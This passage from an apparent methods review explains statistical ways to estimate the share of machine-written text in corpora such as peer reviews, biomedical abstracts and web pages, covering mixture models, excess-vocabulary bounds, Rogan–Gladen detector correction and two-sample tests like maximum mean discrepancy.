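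The method can also compare groups of reviews. At ICLR 2024, the estimated machine-written share was 11.3% for reviews that arrived within three days of the deadline and 8.8% for earlier ones. It was 13.3% among reviewers who never replied to author responses and 3.6% among those who replied four or more times. It was about half as high in reviews that cited other work by name as in those that didn't. Liang and colleagues note that these are correlations, since reviewers who skip citations may also be the ones who use ChatGPT.

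### Later uses of the mixture method

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied the method to 1,121,912 papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. By September 2024, the estimated machine share was about 23% in the abstracts of computer science preprints and 9% in the abstracts of Nature's journals. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, extended the method to consumer complaints, company press releases, job advertisements and United Nations press releases, and found that language model use increased in all four. In tests on company press releases with a known machine share, the error stayed below 3.3 percentage points.

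Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, estimated α separately for each document and called a document AI-assisted if its α was above 15%. By that standard, 26.65% of reviews at the latest ICLR in their data were AI-assisted, almost double the share a year earlier. They also classified 49% of the 2025 metareviews as AI-assisted. Metareviews are the summaries in which senior researchers recommend accepting or rejecting a paper.

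Estimating α for each document turns a population-level method into an item-level detector. A conference has hundreds of thousands of review sentences, but a single review might have only 25, so some human-written reviews will have estimates above 15% by chance. Sharma and colleagues' percentages therefore depend on the error rates at that threshold, as with any detector. Their 26.65% is also a share of reviews, while the earlier 10.6% is a share of sentences, so the two figures don't show that use rose two and a half times.

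Sharma and colleagues found that only 3.31% of ICLR papers passed the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with Liang and colleagues' attribution of about 23% of the sentences in computer science abstracts to machines in September 2024. The gap may be partly because Sharma and colleagues used the full text, where equations and descriptions of methods could dilute the signal. Their machine reference corpus may also have contributed, since it came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and may miss text from other companies' models.

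Two teams used mixture models to estimate the machine-written share of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, and got 18% and 35%. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, attribute the gap to the models and prompts each team used to generate its machine corpus. Any such corpus relies partly on guesswork, because no one knows what scientists type into chatbots.

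### Excess vocabulary

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) avoid that guess in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* by not using a machine corpus. They adapted a method from studies of excess mortality, which compared deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. They did the same for word frequencies in 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

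For each word, they projected the 2024 frequency that would have occurred without language models:

expected frequency in 2024 = f₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(f₂₀₂₂ − f₂₀₂₁, 0)

Here f is the fraction of abstracts that contain the word. The formula assumes that any growth from 2021 to 2022 continued at the same pace through 2024. If a word was in decline, the formula holds it at its 2022 level, which gives a higher expected frequency and a smaller excess than extending the decline would. A word that appeared in 4% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.5% in 2022 would have an expected frequency of 5.5% in 2024. If it appeared in 10%, the gap would be 4.5 percentage points.

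Kobak and colleagues read the gap f − p as a lower bound on the share of abstracts that went through a language model. Rearranging the one-word equation gives f − p = α(q − p), and since q − p can't be more than 1, α must be at least f − p. The bound can be very loose. In the example with 37 sentences in 1,000, the gap is only 2.7 points, while the true share is 30%.

"Delves" appeared 28 times as often in 2024 abstracts as expected. The largest gap between the observed and expected share of abstracts containing a single word was 5.2 percentage points, for "potential". To get a higher lower bound, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set that is too small misses many machine-edited abstracts, while one that is too large matches nearly every human abstract and leaves little room for an excess. A set of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 points,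 and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "particularly", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or roughly 200,000 papers a year.

The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation. Kobak and colleagues tuned both word sets to produce a large gap in the same abstracts, and anything else that changed scientists' style after 2022 could affect both.

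Kobak and colleagues found better evidence that the cause was unusual by running the same calculation for every year from 2013. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above one percentage point. The pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, nearly all of them content words such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, nearly all of them style words. The researchers sorted words into content and style without seeing which year each came from. A change in research topics would not normally make scientists in every field use style words such as "showcasing" more often.

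The bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom, 20% for papers from China, and 41% for computational papers from China. Some of that difference may come from editing, since native speakers might use language models just as often but delete the flowery words. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied a version of the method to that field's abstracts and estimated 15.3% for 2024, close to the biomedical figure.

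### A tighter bound and a much higher figure

Two members of Kobak's team returned to the problem with Lena Holzwarth in August 2026. Their improvement uses a fact that the simple gap ignores: texts that already contain a marker word without any machine help can't show an excess. Since q can't be more than 1,

α ≥ (f − p)/(1 − p)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in the collection, against an expected 33%. The 17-point gap is a lower bound on the machine-written share. Dividing it by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word raises that bound to 25%.

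Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for a set of words so broad that practically every machine-assisted text contains at least one of them. With such a set, q is close to 1 and the lower bound becomes an estimate. They searched for the set with the highest bound, excluding sets with too large a margin of error, and applied the method to about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They estimated the expected frequencies by fitting a trend line to five years of data, 2018 to 2022, instead of two.

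An estimated 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025 had machine help. For the full text of papers, the December 2025 estimate was 89%. It is higher partly because a paper counts if a language model was used on any part of it, and longer texts give more opportunity for that. For 255-word excerpts, the December estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

The published figures for science look wildly inconsistent, in large part because they count different things:

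| Texts | Date | Estimate | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews | 2024 edition | 10.6% | Sentences | Liang and colleagues |
| Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | about 23% | Sentences | Liang and colleagues |
| ICLR reviews | 2025 edition | 26.65% | Reviews with α above 15% | Sharma and colleagues |
| PubMed abstracts | 2024 | at least 13.5% | Abstracts | Kobak and colleagues |
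| Open-access biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% | Abstracts | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Open-access biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% | Papers with any machine help | Holzwarth and colleagues |

Surveys offer some support for the 89% estimate. The publisher Wiley found that over 70% of its survey respondents in mid-2025 used language models for help with writing, and people may underreport such use. Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But their simulation took the human word frequencies as known, so it could not test what happens if human writing changes.

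Using a fixed set of words for 2025, they estimated that 68% of full papers had machine help. At least one of those words appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. By a rough calculation from these numbers, the true share could be 34%, half their estimate, only if about 92% of papers without machine help contained one of the words in 2025. That is roughly eight points above the rate projected for such papers, which would be a large change in three years.

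The American estimate is much more sensitive to error in the projected human rate. In 2022, 93% of papers from the United States already contained these words, and the estimated machine-written share for 2025 is 39%. Since so few papers lack the words, the estimate would fall by half if the human rate were only about one percentage point higher than projected.

### People pick up the models' words

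Both methods take the human rate p from past text. If people read a lot of chatbot prose and start writing "showcase" more often themselves, the methods will count some of their writing as machine-made. It is hard to measure this change in people's word use from written text, since a "delve" in an abstract could come from the author or from ChatGPT. Researchers have therefore turned to speech, where people can't paste in generated sentences.

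Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analyzed 737,083 hours of podcasts, using a classifier to keep only unscripted conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favored, they built a comparison series from other words with a similar history before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison series 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount.

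Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found that model-associated words became moderately more common in 22.1 million words of unscripted science and technology podcasts. Synonyms of those words showed no consistent change. A shift in topics would probably have changed how often the synonyms appeared too.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. So people can pick up a model's word within minutes, but the experiment does not show how long the habit lasts or whether it carries over to formal writing.

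People's own adoption of marker words could distort the estimates very little when those words are rare. If biomedical authors had taken up "delves" at the rate podcasters took up "delve", the frequency of "delves" would have risen by 44%. It rose 28-fold, so borrowing on that scale would account for less than 2% of the excess.

Human borrowing of AI vocabulary is a greater concern for common words. "These" appeared in 50% of abstracts instead of the expected 33%, and a one-half increase in human use would explain the entire difference. Nobody has measured that directly. Yakura and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated in the words ChatGPT favored most, and was less than half as strong across the top tenth of words as in the top hundredth. This suggests that people's use of ordinary words like "these" has changed less. But the highest estimates of AI use depend on broad sets that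 include such words, so borrowing could distort them the most.

Comparisons within the same period also help distinguish reviewers who use ChatGPT from those who have picked up its vocabulary. A reviewer who has absorbed ChatGPT's vocabulary should use it just as much two weeks before a deadline as two days before. Liang and colleagues found that the estimated share rose near deadlines, which fits direct use better, although people who review late may differ from those who review early. Nature's journals showed no rise in 2023, which also counts against a general change in how scientists wrote reviews that year.

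People can also avoid a word once they know it makes them sound like a chatbot. In the podcasts, "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of data, it was 15% below its comparison series in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all topics. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that borrowing and avoidance bias their estimates in opposite directions, and say it is unclear which is stronger. They expect both effects to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing.

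### Newer models drop old favorites

The machine rate q also changes, and much faster than human usage. In the earlier example, a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of machine sentences. A newer model might use it in only 3%. If that model writes 30% of a dataset, the word appears in 1.6% of sentences, and an analyst with the old reference corpus will estimate a machine share of about 7%.

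*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. It found that the well-known marker words spiked in 2024 and then became less common, with "delve" in decline by 2026. Authors may have learned to delete them, or the models may have stopped producing them. The paper also found a shift toward a wider vocabulary and denser word choice, which did not reverse.

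Testing the models directly helps separate the two explanations. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and found that the newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Most of the models still overused "furthermore", but GPT-5 nano did not. In real abstracts, "furthermore" rose sharply but has recently fallen almost back to its old trend, which could mean that more authors are using models like GPT-5 nano.

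The turnover also appears in Korean. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that by 2026 one group of marker words was declining and another was rising. EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model from December 2024, used the declining words about as often as OpenAI's 2024 model or more often. Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, used them much less and favored the rising group. A model's vocabulary therefore seemed to depend more on its release year than on its maker, although the study covered only five models.

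A reference corpus can go out of date almost completely. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested item-level detectors on rewrites by 23 model versions. A detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company. Detectors trained on all of a company's earlier versions still worked on most new ones, and the worst failures came when vocabulary changed most between versions. The mixture method uses only vocabulary, so it is likely to have the same weakness.

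Holzwarth and colleagues kept the word list from 2024 and still found rising use through December 2025. Almost all the words on it were still more common in 2025 than in 2022, perhaps because the list includes ordinary words such as "these" and "potential" that newer models have not dropped. If some of the listed words have faded, the estimates would be too low.

One remedy is to fit several models at once. Geng and colleagues give each combination of model and prompt its own share, and choose the shares that best reproduce the observed change in every word's frequency. In simplified form,

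f_w / p_w ≈ η₀ + Σ ηₘ × (qₘ,w / p_w)

where f_w is the observed frequency of word w, p_w is the frequency expected from people, qₘ,w is the frequency in model m's text, η₀ is the human share, ηₘ is model m's share, and all the shares add up to 1. With both old and new models in the mix, a fall in "delve" no longer has to mean a fall in AI use.

The estimated share for each model is less certain than the total, because models write in similar ways. Geng and colleagues found that classifiers had difficulty identifying which of several models had produced a text. The list of models also needs regular additions. If the 2026 estimate includes models that the 2025 estimate left out, part of any increase may come from the better reference corpus, so the analyst has to recompute the earlier years with the new corpus before comparing them.

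## Correcting the counts that item-level detectors produce

The formula that turns a word's frequency into a machine-written share, α = (f − p)/(q − p), also works for an item-level detector. Like a telltale word, a detector's flag appears on a larger share of machine texts than of human ones. The human rate p becomes the false-positive rate, and the machine rate q becomes the sensitivity:

α = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

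Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two sources of flags, which are machine items that the detector catches and human items that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

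Solving for α gives the corrected share. In the essay example, the detector flagged 9.8% of 1,000 essays, so the corrected share is (0.098 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 10%, which matches the true share. If half the essays were machine-written, the detector would flag 41%, and the correction would raise that to 50%.

The division also magnifies random error. If the 1,000 essays are a random sample from a much larger pool, the 95% margin of error on the pool's share is 2.4 percentage points. The earlier margin of 15 essays applied only to the 1,000 essays themselves. Analysts usually estimate the error rates from test data, which adds more uncertainty. With 250 human and 250 machine test essays, the margin grows to 3.2 points. The human test essays add about ten times as much variance as the machine ones, because most of the pool is human. An analyst who expects a low prevalence should therefore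 use mostly human texts to estimate the error rates.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how imprecise a corrected count can be. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction lowers that to 2.4%. But the false-positive rate came from a trial with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than the estimate itself, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate on those 32 people.

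### When the false-positive rate is wrong

Suppose the university believes its detector's false-positive rate is 2%, but it is really 4% on these students' essays. With 100 machine-written essays in 1,000, the detector flags 80 of them and 36 human ones. The flagged share is 11.6%, and the correction gives 12.3%. The same mistake does more or less damage at other levels of prevalence:

| True machine share | Flagged share | Corrected estimate |
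|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 42.0% | 51.3% |

The estimate is slightly high at 50% prevalence and three and a half times too high at 1%. The extra false alarms come only from human items, so there are more of them when prevalence is low, and they are numerous relative to the few machine items. An error in the assumed sensitivity distorts the estimate most at high prevalence (see "What paraphrasing and obfuscation do to aggregate estimates").

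The correction sometimes gives an impossible result. If the detector flagged only 1% of essays, the corrected share would be −1.3%. A negative share can occur by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it means that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

A safer approach is to measure the false-positive rate on similar material from before ChatGPT, as Isley and colleagues did with admissions essays. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) did this for computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv, which had stopped accepting unpublished review papers because it thought many were machine-written. They used the adjective-based mixture method of Liang and colleagues, whose estimates can need the same correction. On abstracts from 2020 to 2022, it attributed 13.1% of review papers to machines but only 1.9% of other papers. Correcting both groups with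 the 1.9% rate would have made a set of entirely human reviews look about 11% machine-written. They corrected each group with its own rate and still found more machine writing in reviews, 21.4% against 14.0% for 2023 to 2025.

Machine-learning researchers use the term quantification for estimating how common each class is in a set without needing every label to be right. They call the raw count of flags "classify and count" and the Rogan–Gladen correction "adjusted count". Other quantification methods skip the threshold and fit a mixture to the whole range of scores. Quantification methods usually assume that only the proportions of the classes change between the test data and the new data, while the distribution of items within each class stays the same, but web pages violate this assumption badly.

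### Five million web pages

A detector's false-positive rate varies across the web, so Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated separate error rates for many kinds of page. They used all 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published from January 2019 to August 2026. In each snapshot, they divided websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with links from many other well-linked sites. They took all of the roughly 900 sites in the top tier and a sample from each of the others, then chose random pages from each site. This gave them 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text.

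They ran Open Pangram, a free model from the company behind Pangram, on every page, and Binoculars on pages that contained English. They had set both thresholds to flag 1% of human texts in standard test collections. On English-only pages from before 2022, the actual rates were 4.5% for Open Pangram and 3.0% for Binoculars. On pages that mixed English with another language, Open Pangram flagged 28.5%. The rates also varied with the kind of page:

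| English-only pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram false positives | Binoculars false positives |
|---|---|---|
| .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Short pages (500 to 900 characters) | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| Long pages (1,800 characters or more) | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| Most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Least central sites | 2.7% | 2.9% |

The flagged early pages could in principle have been machine-generated. To check, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on a random sample of 20,100 of the old pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram 4 flagged two, and Open Pangram had flagged neither of those.

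Their statistical model sorts pages into cells by language, length, centrality tier and domain ending. In each cell, a page is machine-made with probability θ, and each detector has its own sensitivity s and false-positive rate φ. The probability that both detectors flag a page is then

P(both flag) = θ s₁s₂ + (1 − θ) φ₁φ₂

The other combinations of flags have similar formulas, and with one detector the formula reduces to the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction. The formula assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently. This held on old English pages, where both detectors flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But on machine text, the two detectors tended to miss the same items.

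Many cells have too few pages for reliable error rates, so the model is hierarchical and builds each cell's false-positive rate from effects that many cells share, such as one for .edu sites and one for long pages. It is also Bayesian, starting with a range of plausible values for every unknown quantity and updating all the ranges together from the data, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the range for prevalence. Visokay and colleagues weighted each cell by its number of pages in the full snapshot to undo their oversampling of central sites.

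An estimated 23.6% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, which include WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central ones, mostly small businesses, local groups and personal pages. Differences in language, length and domain ending don't explain this gap. A raw count would have understated the gap, because Open Pangram's false-positive rate was about three times as high on the most central sites.

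The raw and corrected curves differ most clearly before ChatGPT's release. Open Pangram flagged about 8% of the random sample of pages from 2019 to 2021, while the corrected estimate for December 2021 is about 2%. Some of that difference comes from weighting, since the raw curve counts every sampled page equally. Even 2% is probably too high, because Pangram 4 found so little machine text, so the model still seems to include some false positives.

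### How firm is the 24%?

The narrow interval depends on Visokay and colleagues' assumption that each detector's error rates shifted once after 2021 and then stayed constant. The data can't test this assumption because no large set of pages from after 2021 is known to be human. A rise in flags could therefore come from more machine text or from more mistakes on newer human pages. Fifteen versions of the model that made this assumption and let prevalence change over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fit the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift gradually instead, and the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

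Sensitivity is the other weak point, because the web contains no labeled machine pages to measure it on. Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the machine text in English test collections. When Visokay and colleagues left out the collections that overlapped with its training data, its average sensitivity on fully machine-written text fell from 90% to 72.5%. Yet the values they report for the fitted model imply a sensitivity of roughly 93% on English pages after 2021. If the true sensitivity were 72.5%, the estimated machine-generated share for English-only pages would rise from 33% to over 40%, by a rough calculation.

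Binoculars, the second detector, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest snapshots, so the estimate is mostly a corrected count from Open Pangram.

### Why the published figures differ

Other recent measurements look incompatible with 24%. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on random samples of English pages from Common Crawl and flagged 10% in July 2026 (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center). Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from a marketing agency, reported that half of new English articles were primarily machine-written. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) flagged 9.1% of 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*). Their team included staff of Pangram, whose detector they used.

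| Study | Items counted | Date | Detector | Error correction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters | August 2026 | Open Pangram, Binoculars | Yes | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | Open Pangram | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram | No | 35% |
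| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | No | 49.9% |
| Russell and colleagues | New US newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | Pangram | No | 9.1% |

The widest gaps between estimates come from differences in which pages or articles are counted. A snapshot of the web includes many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and removing them raises Pew's share from 10% to 35%. That 35% covers only pages with a publication date, an unusual group that makes up 10% to 15% of all pages. Graphite counted only dated articles and listicles with a particular kind of markup, which probably favors commercial publishers. Newspapers, which have editors and reputations to protect, are at the low end. Russell and colleagues flagged 1.7% of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000.

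Different denominators may also explain why the two studies disagree about the trend. Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year before January 2025 and 8.1 points a year afterward. The share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new articles is flat, because new pages keep joining or replacing old ones. But for that growth to speed up, either pages must be added or replaced faster, or machine writing must be spreading in pages that aren't articles.

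The missing correction has a fairly small effect. Graphite's detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed about 1.1% of test articles that models had written from summaries. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with these averages lowers Graphite's estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%. Russell and colleagues found 5 false flags in 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT, a rate of 0.1%. Those pieces came from three national newspapers, while most of the 186,507 articles in their study came from smaller ones. If the false-positive rate on local news were 1%, their estimate would still be about 8% assuming perfect sensitivity, and correcting for imperfect sensitivity would raise it.

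Correcting Pew's 10% for detector error can't reconcile it with the 24% either. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false positive rate and the lower sensitivity of 72.5%, the corrected figure is still only about 13%. Pew also counted only English pages, which should have made its figure the higher one, because Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

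The two teams used the same detector on the same archive but set it up differently. Pew scored the whole body text of every page, however short, and chose a threshold that matched the results of Pangram's commercial version. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text, dropped pages that had too little of it, and used a threshold that flagged more old pages. They calculate that without the extraction and the length rule, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. Those two steps account for much of the gap, and the threshold is a likely cause of the rest.

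Pew also ran the commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 of the pages. The detector flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT and showed the same upward trend afterward. This makes it less likely that growing errors in Open Pangram produced most of the rise, although the two detectors come from one company and may share weaknesses.

In newspapers, the estimated share of machine-generated text is higher for non-English text than for English text, but on the web it is lower. Russell and colleagues flagged 8.0% of English newspaper articles and 31.0% of those in other languages, most of them Spanish. Machine translation doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the detector's scores fell on average when they translated 300 articles into 12 languages. Bilingual local newsrooms may use AI more. The web estimate for non-English pages is less certain, because Open Pangram caught only 36% of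 machine text in the non-English test collection. Plausible versions of the model put the share between 13% and 18%.

### From the total back to the single item

An estimated prevalence also answers the question that an instructor faces with one flagged essay, because it supplies the missing base rate. Edwards and colleagues give the formula:

probability that a flagged item is machine-made = sensitivity × α / flagged share

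A flagged essay has a 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.098 = 82% chance of being machine-written. The 10% is the prior, the probability that an essay is machine-written before anyone runs the detector. An unflagged essay still has about a 2% chance of being machine-written.

A wrong false-positive rate distorts the estimated share of correct flags more than the prevalence estimate. If the true rate is 4% and the university assumes 2%, it estimates a prevalence of 12.3%, which is about two percentage points too high. It also calculates that 85% of flags are correct when the real figure is 69%, so it believes that humans wrote 15% of the flagged essays when they wrote 31%.

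The prior for an item should come from similar items. Visokay and colleagues estimate the prevalence of machine-generated text at 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites. Open Pangram's false-positive rates on older English-language pages from those sites were 5.2% and 3.4%. If its sensitivity were 90%, a flag would be right about 88% of the time on .com pages and 62% on .gov pages.

A detector's score contains more information than a flag, and an analyst can use it in the same way:

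odds that the item is machine-made = α/(1 − α) × (how often machine items get this score / how often human items do)

For a simple flag, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.02 = 40, so a 1% prior gives odds of 0.4 to 1, or a 29% chance that the essay is machine-generated, compared with 82% at a 10% prior. Two students could therefore submit the same essay and get very different probabilities because their classmates use machine-generated text at different rates. These probabilities are a sound way to decide which essays to read more closely, but a poor basis for punishing anyone.

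A university could instead require evidence strong enough to be convincing even when few essays are machine-written. To be 95% sure that a flagged essay is machine-written when only 1% of essays are, it would need a detector that flags machine-written essays about 1,900 times as often as human ones. If the detector catches 80% of machine-written essays, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.04%. Confirming that rate would take roughly 7,000 human essays from comparable students with no false flags.

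## Testing whether two datasets come from the same source

Most of the estimates so far require information about machine text, such as a detector's sensitivity or a corpus of reviews by GPT-4. A two-sample test needs only the dataset in question and a human reference corpus, so it suits an analyst who doesn't know which model to look for. It checks whether the two datasets differ by more than chance would explain, and it gives a p-value, not an estimate of the machine-written share.

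### Shuffling the labels

The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that both sets are random samples from the same distribution. If so, the labels "reference" and "new data" are arbitrary, and an analyst can reassign them at random to learn how large a difference chance produces. This is the permutation procedure:

1. Compute a number that measures how different the two sets are.
2. Pool all the items, shuffle them, deal them into two sets of the original sizes, and compute the number again.
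3. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 1,000.
4. Take the fraction of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. This fraction is the p-value.

If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1.2%, and an analyst working at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis. The procedure works for ratings, texts or images, but the items must be independent. If some posts come from the same thread, the analyst should shuffle whole threads rather than individual posts.

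### Maximum mean discrepancy

Comparing averages is the obvious way to measure the difference, but two sets can have the same average and still look nothing alike. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares items in pairs instead. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two items. Squared MMD is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them:

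MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ come from the first set, y and y′ from the second, and E is an average over pairs. When both sets come from the same distribution, items are as similar across the sets as within them, and the terms cancel.

Suppose three people rate a product 1, 3 and 5, and three machine-generated ratings are 2, 3 and 4. Both sets average 3, but the machine's is narrower. A linear kernel multiplies the two ratings. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2), is 1 for identical ratings and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Counting every pair, including each rating with itself, gives:

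| Average similarity | Linear kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Within the human ratings | 9 | 0.39 |
| Within the machine ratings | 9 | 0.63 |
| Between the two sets | 9 | 0.41 |
| MMD² | 0 | 0.20 |

The linear kernel responds only to the means, so it gives zero. The Gaussian kernel gives 0.20, mostly because the machine ratings are so close to each other. ("Low variance and sameness in machine-generated answers" covers direct measures of that narrowness.)

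A value of 0.20 from six ratings is no evidence that the sources differ. Of the 20 ways to split the ratings into two sets of three, 16 give a value at least that large, so the p-value is 0.8. With 300 ratings on each side in the same proportions, random shuffles would give about 0.004 on average, and 0.20 could not plausibly arise by chance.

MMD is proportional to the machine share α, so MMD² is proportional to α². If only 10% of the new ratings were machine-made and the rest matched the reference, the true MMD² would be 0.002, about half of what shuffling alone produces with 300 ratings in each dataset. The test would usually miss a difference that small, so a failure to reject is weak evidence that a dataset has no machine-made ratings.

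### Training a classifier to separate the sets

A Gaussian kernel works well on a five-point scale but often poorly on text, where the differences are spread over thousands of features. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a way to learn the relevant features from the data. The analyst labels the reference items 0 and the new items 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing. With 400 test items, accuracy would then average 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so anything above about 54% rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

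If a tenth of the new data is machine-made, no classifier can distinguish the new data from the reference with more than 55% accuracy, even if the machine items are unmistakable, because the other nine tenths look just like the reference. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test using a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% rejects the hypothesis that the two datasets come from the same source 64% of the time with 400 test items and 94% of the time with 1,000.

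The classifier's accuracy is easy to interpret, and the analyst can inspect which features the classifier relied on. But accuracy ignores how confident the classifier was in each answer. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) showed that the accuracy test is equivalent to MMD with a very crude kernel, and proposed training a better one. Their kernel compares items through a neural network, which they train to maximize MMD² divided by its standard deviation. This approximately maximizes power, the chance of detecting a real difference. The analyst has to train on one part of the data and test on another, because a kernel tuned to the test items would pick up their random quirks.

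### When machine text comes from several models

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, applied trained kernels to language-model text, treating a paragraph as a set of sentences. They found that training became unstable when the machine examples came from several models. The term E[k(y, y′)] in the training objective favors kernels that make machine texts similar to each other. Texts by GPT-2 and ChatGPT are not very similar, and a kernel that makes them so also spreads out the human texts, so the estimated distance fluctuates widely.

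Their remedy was to drop that term during training and maximize E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)], again divided by its standard deviation. The kernel then only has to pull human texts together and push machine texts away from them. They restored the full formula for testing, so that two sets from the same distribution have a distance of zero. With 1,000 training paragraphs from a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to questions, the power was:

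| Machine text from | Classifier test (average scores) | Kernel trained with full MMD | Kernel trained without the machine–machine term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-Neo | 67% | 74% | 85% |
| ChatGPT, GPT-Neo, GPT-3 | 67% | 78% | 86% |
| ChatGPT, two sizes of GPT-2 | 56% | 62% | 80% |

The classifier test in the table compares average scores. The version that counts correct classifications reached only 60% on ChatGPT. The remedy makes a large difference with three models but little with one. It also helped on text from models absent from the training data, raising power from 38% to 62% on one and from 51% to 78% on another. The benefit shrinks with more training data, and with 3,100 training paragraphs the gain on the ChatGPT and GPT-Neo mixture fell from 11 points to 3.

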